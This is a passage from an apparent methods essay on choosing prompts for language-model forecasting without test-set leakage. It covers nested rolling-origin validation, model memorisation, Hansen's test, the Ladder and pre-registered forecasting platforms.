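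Different shops still share holidays, weather and price rises. If the chain chooses a prompt on 160 shops in December and scores it on 40 others in the same December, the prompt may score well because it suits that month. Scoring the 40 shops on later months removes this problem. Because of these shared shocks, 160 shops in one quarter also provide much less evidence than 160 independent windows.

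### How much history to keep

Evaluation with a rolling origin can use an expanding history, which keeps all past values, or a sliding one, which drops the oldest as it moves. In tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, choosing models with a sliding history instead of an expanding one raised the loss from 0.28% to 0.34%, and from 1.39% to 1.70% on the shorter series. The test was rather severe because their sliding version trained on only a tenth of the available data at a time.

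With prompts, the analyst decides both how many past values to put in the prompt and how many past windows to use when comparing prompts. The number of past values is part of the configuration, so she can include different lengths among her candidates. If she tries each prompt with 12 and with 24 months of history, she has ten configurations. But when she forecasts from an origin at month 12, the two versions of each prompt are identical, because only 12 months of history exist. They differ fully only at origins from month 24 onward, so at outer origin 33 she has just three inner windows on which to compare them properly.

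### Validation windows the model remembers

A forecaster may test a language model on values from after its training cut-off but choose the prompt on older windows, which the model may have memorized. The prompt with the lowest validation error may then be the one that best triggers recall, perhaps because it names the dataset or gives exact dates. Conventional forecasting methods mostly don't have this problem.

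Suppose a prompt that contains only the numbers has an error of 5 on both the validation and test windows. A second prompt also names the series and its dates. Its error is 6 when the model has to forecast, but recall lowers it to 3 on the validation windows. The forecaster therefore chooses the second prompt and gets an error of 6 in the test. The error she reports is accurate, since nothing leaked into the test window, but her forecasts are worse than the first prompt's would have been. If the test window also predates the model's training cut-off, recall lowers the error there too, and the results don't show the mistake.

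The risk is greatest for public data and much lower for a shop's own sales figures, unless the shop has published them. Developers who submit forecasting models' results to fev-bench must report any overlap between their training data and its tasks. Shchur and colleagues list an overlap of 28% of tasks for one model and between 0 and 10% for the other pretrained models in their main results. Those models train on numerical series, and their developers publish which data they used, but a forecaster usually can't find out what data a large language model was trained on.

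The cleanest remedy is to take the inner windows from after the model's release too, but this can leave very few. If the model came out six months ago, monthly data provide only two separate three-month windows, and the forecaster would do better to keep a default prompt or average the forecasts from several. She can also remove names and dates from the prompts, though a model may still recognise a famous series from its values, and removing the dates can make holiday effects harder to forecast.

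Comparing the prompts' rankings before and after the model's training cut-off can help detect recall. If a prompt leads by a wide margin on old windows and the lead vanishes on new ones, recall is a likely explanation, though the series may also have changed. The forecaster should repeat this check whenever she changes models, because a newer model has a later cut-off and may have memorized windows that fell after the old model's cut-off.

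### When ordinary cross-validation is enough

Keeping everything in time order uses data inefficiently because the earliest values are never used for testing. Ordinary cross-validation tests on every value by also training on later ones. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, showed that this is acceptable for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value only from the values before it, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. Roughly, this means the model has captured all the regular patterns in the series, so one error doesn't help predict the next. In their simulations and a real example, cross-validation performed better than testing only on the end of the series.

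Lusompa (2025) argues in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that some bias remains even then. For example, if each month's value is a fixed fraction of the previous month's plus unpredictable noise, a test on June leaves June out, estimates the fraction from the other months, and predicts June from May. But June's value still affects the estimate, because it is the input for predicting July. The estimated fraction is therefore correlated with June's noise, which biases the measured error. This bias can differ between models, so it can change which one is selected.

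Lusompa also shows that the bias disappears as the series grows and is zero for the last value, which isn't an input for anything later. A rolling origin makes every test value the last one in this sense, because the model is fitted before any later value exists. The argument is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how large the bias is in practice.

An off-the-shelf language model has no fraction to estimate, so this bias probably matters little when choosing from a short, fixed list of prompts. But in a refinement loop, if the refiner works on a later window, the history in that window's prompt includes the values to be scored, and the refiner can read them. Leaving out values from the middle of a series also gives the model an odd task. Bergmeir himself points out in a section of *Forecasting* (2020) that many forecasting methods have trouble with the gaps.

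An experiment with conventional neural networks suggests that the validation design affects how much a leak lowers the measured error. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) forecast 1,462 days of temperatures with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step. In the leaky version, they cut the series into short windows of inputs and outcomes before splitting it, so windows near a boundary mixed training and test values. In the clean version, they split the series first. The table shows how much the leak lowered the error for ten-day windows at increasing lags, which they treat as forecasting further ahead.

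| Validation design | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80% for training, last 20% for testing | 0.2% | −2.5% | 2.6% |
| 70% training, 10% validation, 20% testing | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, in blocks | 3.7% | 19.3% | 20.5% |

Splits in time order have one or two boundaries, while ten folds have many, so it makes sense that the leak had a larger effect with ten folds. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because at lag 2 the clean ten-fold error had a standard deviation of 0.47 over repeated runs, larger than the 0.40 gap the leak produced. The experiment covers only one series and one small network, and the leak came from careless windowing, not from choosing a configuration by its test error.

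### An equity study with one choice left outside

In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) follows the nested design for one setting but departs from it for another. The study forecasts the returns of up to 1,000 American stocks over the next 5 to 120 minutes. It compares 12 ways of selecting past months for training, combining four sampling policies with three amounts of data.

For each test month, a two-month validation block determines the number of training passes over the data. A new model then trains for that many passes on the selected months plus the validation block, and stays frozen for the next month. Repeating this for 12 configurations over 22 months took 264 final fits. The refit is useful because the validation months are the most recent data available, and they can be used for training once the number of passes has been chosen.

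The number of passes is therefore properly nested, but the choice among the 12 configurations is not. The headline results list the best configuration at each horizon, and Chalvatzis states that these configurations were identified after observing the test results.

The appendix gives separate results for 2025 and for 2026 up to October, so the missing step can be tried. The table shows how the best configuration from 2025 did in 2026. Scores are rank correlations between forecast and actual returns, multiplied by 100, so higher is better. In the configuration labels, R, M and U stand for sampling policies, and the numbers for months of training data. At 15 and 25 minutes, two configurations tied for first in 2025.

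| Horizon | Best in 2025 | Its 2025 score | Its 2026 score | Mean of all 12 in 2026 | Averaged forecasts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | R6 | 2.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 10 minutes | M6 | 2.23 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 20 minutes | M6 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| 30 minutes | U12 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 60 minutes | U12 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 120 minutes | U12 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

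In five of the six cases, the 2025 winner did worse in 2026 than the average configuration. Scores fell in general, so luck in 2025 doesn't explain the whole drop from one year to the next, but the general fall doesn't affect the comparison within 2026. Averaging the forecasts of all 12 models beat the 2025 winner in all six cases, and beat both tied winners at the other two horizons. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from one choice at one date and the horizons are related. Stock returns are also close to unpredictable, which makes them a hard case for any selection rule.

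### Partial remedies when nesting costs too much

Two statistical methods limit the bias in the error estimate when a researcher has already searched for prompts on the test window, or when the loop takes too much compute to run at every outer origin.

White's Reality Check, described earlier, estimates how large a lead the best candidate could get by luck. Hansen (2005), in *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability*, developed a more sensitive version. White's method measures leads in raw units, so a candidate with highly variable errors can dominate the result. Hansen instead divides each lead by its standard error. White's method also assumes every candidate is exactly as good as the benchmark, so adding poor candidates weakens the evidence for a good one. Hansen's method largely ignores candidates that fall behind the benchmark by more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where n is the number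 of test periods. With 36 windows, the limit is about 1.6 standard errors.

A researcher with 30 prompts could use the test to check whether any of them truly beats a plain default. The result is a yes or no, without an estimate of the winning prompt's error. Like White's method, the test needs the errors of every prompt tried and assumes that the prompts' relative accuracy stays stable over time. It also assumes that the list of prompts doesn't depend on the test results, so it can't be used if a loop wrote the prompts in response to those results.

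Blum and Hardt (2015) designed the Ladder for competitions where people keep submitting after seeing their scores. It shows a new score only if that score beats the best so far by more than a set step, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the step is 0.05 and the first prompt has an MAE of 0.41. The Ladder shows 0.40. If a second prompt has an MAE of 0.38, the improvement is too small, so the Ladder shows 0.40 again. If a third has an MAE of 0.33, the improvement is larger than the step, and the Ladder shows 0.35. This hides small lucky gains, so people can't build on them.

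For errors between 0 and 1, Blum and Hardt proved that after k submissions the score shown differs from the true error of the best submission by at most the order of

( ln(kn) / n )^(1/3)

where n is the number of independent test examples. The number of submissions hardly matters, because it appears only inside the logarithm. The number of examples matters a great deal. Ignoring constants, five submissions on 10,000 examples give about 0.10, but on 36 windows they give about 0.52, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecast windows are also seldom independent.

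The Ladder requires someone else to hold the outcomes and release only the score. A refiner that reads the true values, as in FLAIRR-TS, bypasses it. For most forecasting studies, the Ladder is therefore less useful as a guarantee than as a reason to give refiners less feedback.

### Rerunning a loop with earlier feedback

If a published loop may have used the test values as feedback, a control experiment can measure how much that mattered. The researcher runs the loop twice for each test window. The first run gets its feedback from the test window, and the second from the H values just before the forecast origin. The second run must forecast those values from an origin H steps earlier, so the data in its prompts during refinement must end at that earlier origin. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the starting prompt and the number of rounds. The researcher then scores the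 starting prompt and both final prompts on the test window.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Source of feedback | MAE on the test window |
|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 0.41 |
| The window before the origin | 0.39 |
| The test window itself | 0.31 |

Feedback from the test window appears to lower the error by 0.10, but a real forecaster could get only 0.02 of that reduction. If the last two rows were nearly equal, the doubt about the original result would hardly matter, even if that result had been produced with the wrong window.

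The gap of 0.08 could also arise without any leak, because a prompt tuned on the previous window may be slightly out of date. To check, the researcher can also score the prompts on the window after the test window. If tuning on the test window produced a lasting improvement, the prompt tuned there should stay ahead on the later window. If it falls back to the level of the starting prompt, its advantage came from the particular values it was tuned on.

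The experiment needs many windows because a single pair of runs could differ by chance. With five rounds per loop and 36 test windows, the two versions take about 400 forecasts plus the refiner's calls, which is modest compared with what most studies of this kind already run. The experiment also doesn't require the original authors' help, provided they have published their prompts and settings.

### Registering forecasts before the outcomes exist

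All these checks rely on researchers to keep the test values out of the search. The strongest check removes the temptation by having them submit forecasts before the values exist. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a public platform that does this for energy data, such as electricity prices, demand and wind generation. Each round has five steps:

1. The platform opens a round for a group of related series.
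2. It sends participants the latest values, up to the present.
3. Participants upload their forecasts.
4. The platform stops accepting forecasts before the next value appears. For quarter-hourly data, that leaves less than 15 minutes.
5. Once all the outcomes are in, it computes the errors.

The platform started with 186 series in 14 groups and opens a new round for each group every day. It keeps the data as they stood at each moment, so reruns don't include later corrections. Nobody has the outcomes when a round opens, so the training data can't be contaminated with them, the prompt can't contain future information, and a refinement loop can't use the answers.

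The first published results are weaker evidence than the protocol suggests, because they come from a simulation of 2025 that replayed known data, with over 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million values. Models entered the simulation only from their release dates and ran with the settings their developers recommended, which removes most of the danger of replaying known data. The intervals around the models' ratings also need caution, because the platform computes them by replaying the same rounds in random order. They show how much the order affects the ratings, not how much the ratings would change with different rounds.

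Registration alone doesn't stop a team from entering 20 prompts under different names and publicizing only the best one. To prevent this, the team has to name its main entry in advance or publish all 20 results.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, faced this problem when it compared a team of the best bots with professional forecasters. In its 2024 contests, it chose the team by ranking bots on questions that only bots had answered, then compared the team with the professionals on questions that both had answered. Luck on the first set could help a bot join the team but could not raise the team's score on the second. If Metaculus had picked the bots by their scores on the shared questions, the comparison would have favoured them. The two sets aren't fully independent, since questions from the same season can depend on the same event.

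Shchur and colleagues say they did not build fev-bench this way because researchers would have to wait months for the outcomes, which is too slow for model development. Hidden test data, as in Kaggle competitions, would avoid the wait, but the organisers would have to limit submissions and could not show researchers which series their model forecast badly. Shchur and colleagues regard both designs as complements to a public benchmark.

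The wait depends on the data. TS-Arena forecasts one to three days ahead, so a single round takes days, but a reliable ranking takes many rounds. The shop analyst would need nine years to collect 36 separate three-month windows from one shop. She can still register a forecast each quarter with little effort, by sending the forecast and the prompt's name to a colleague before the first sales figures arrive.
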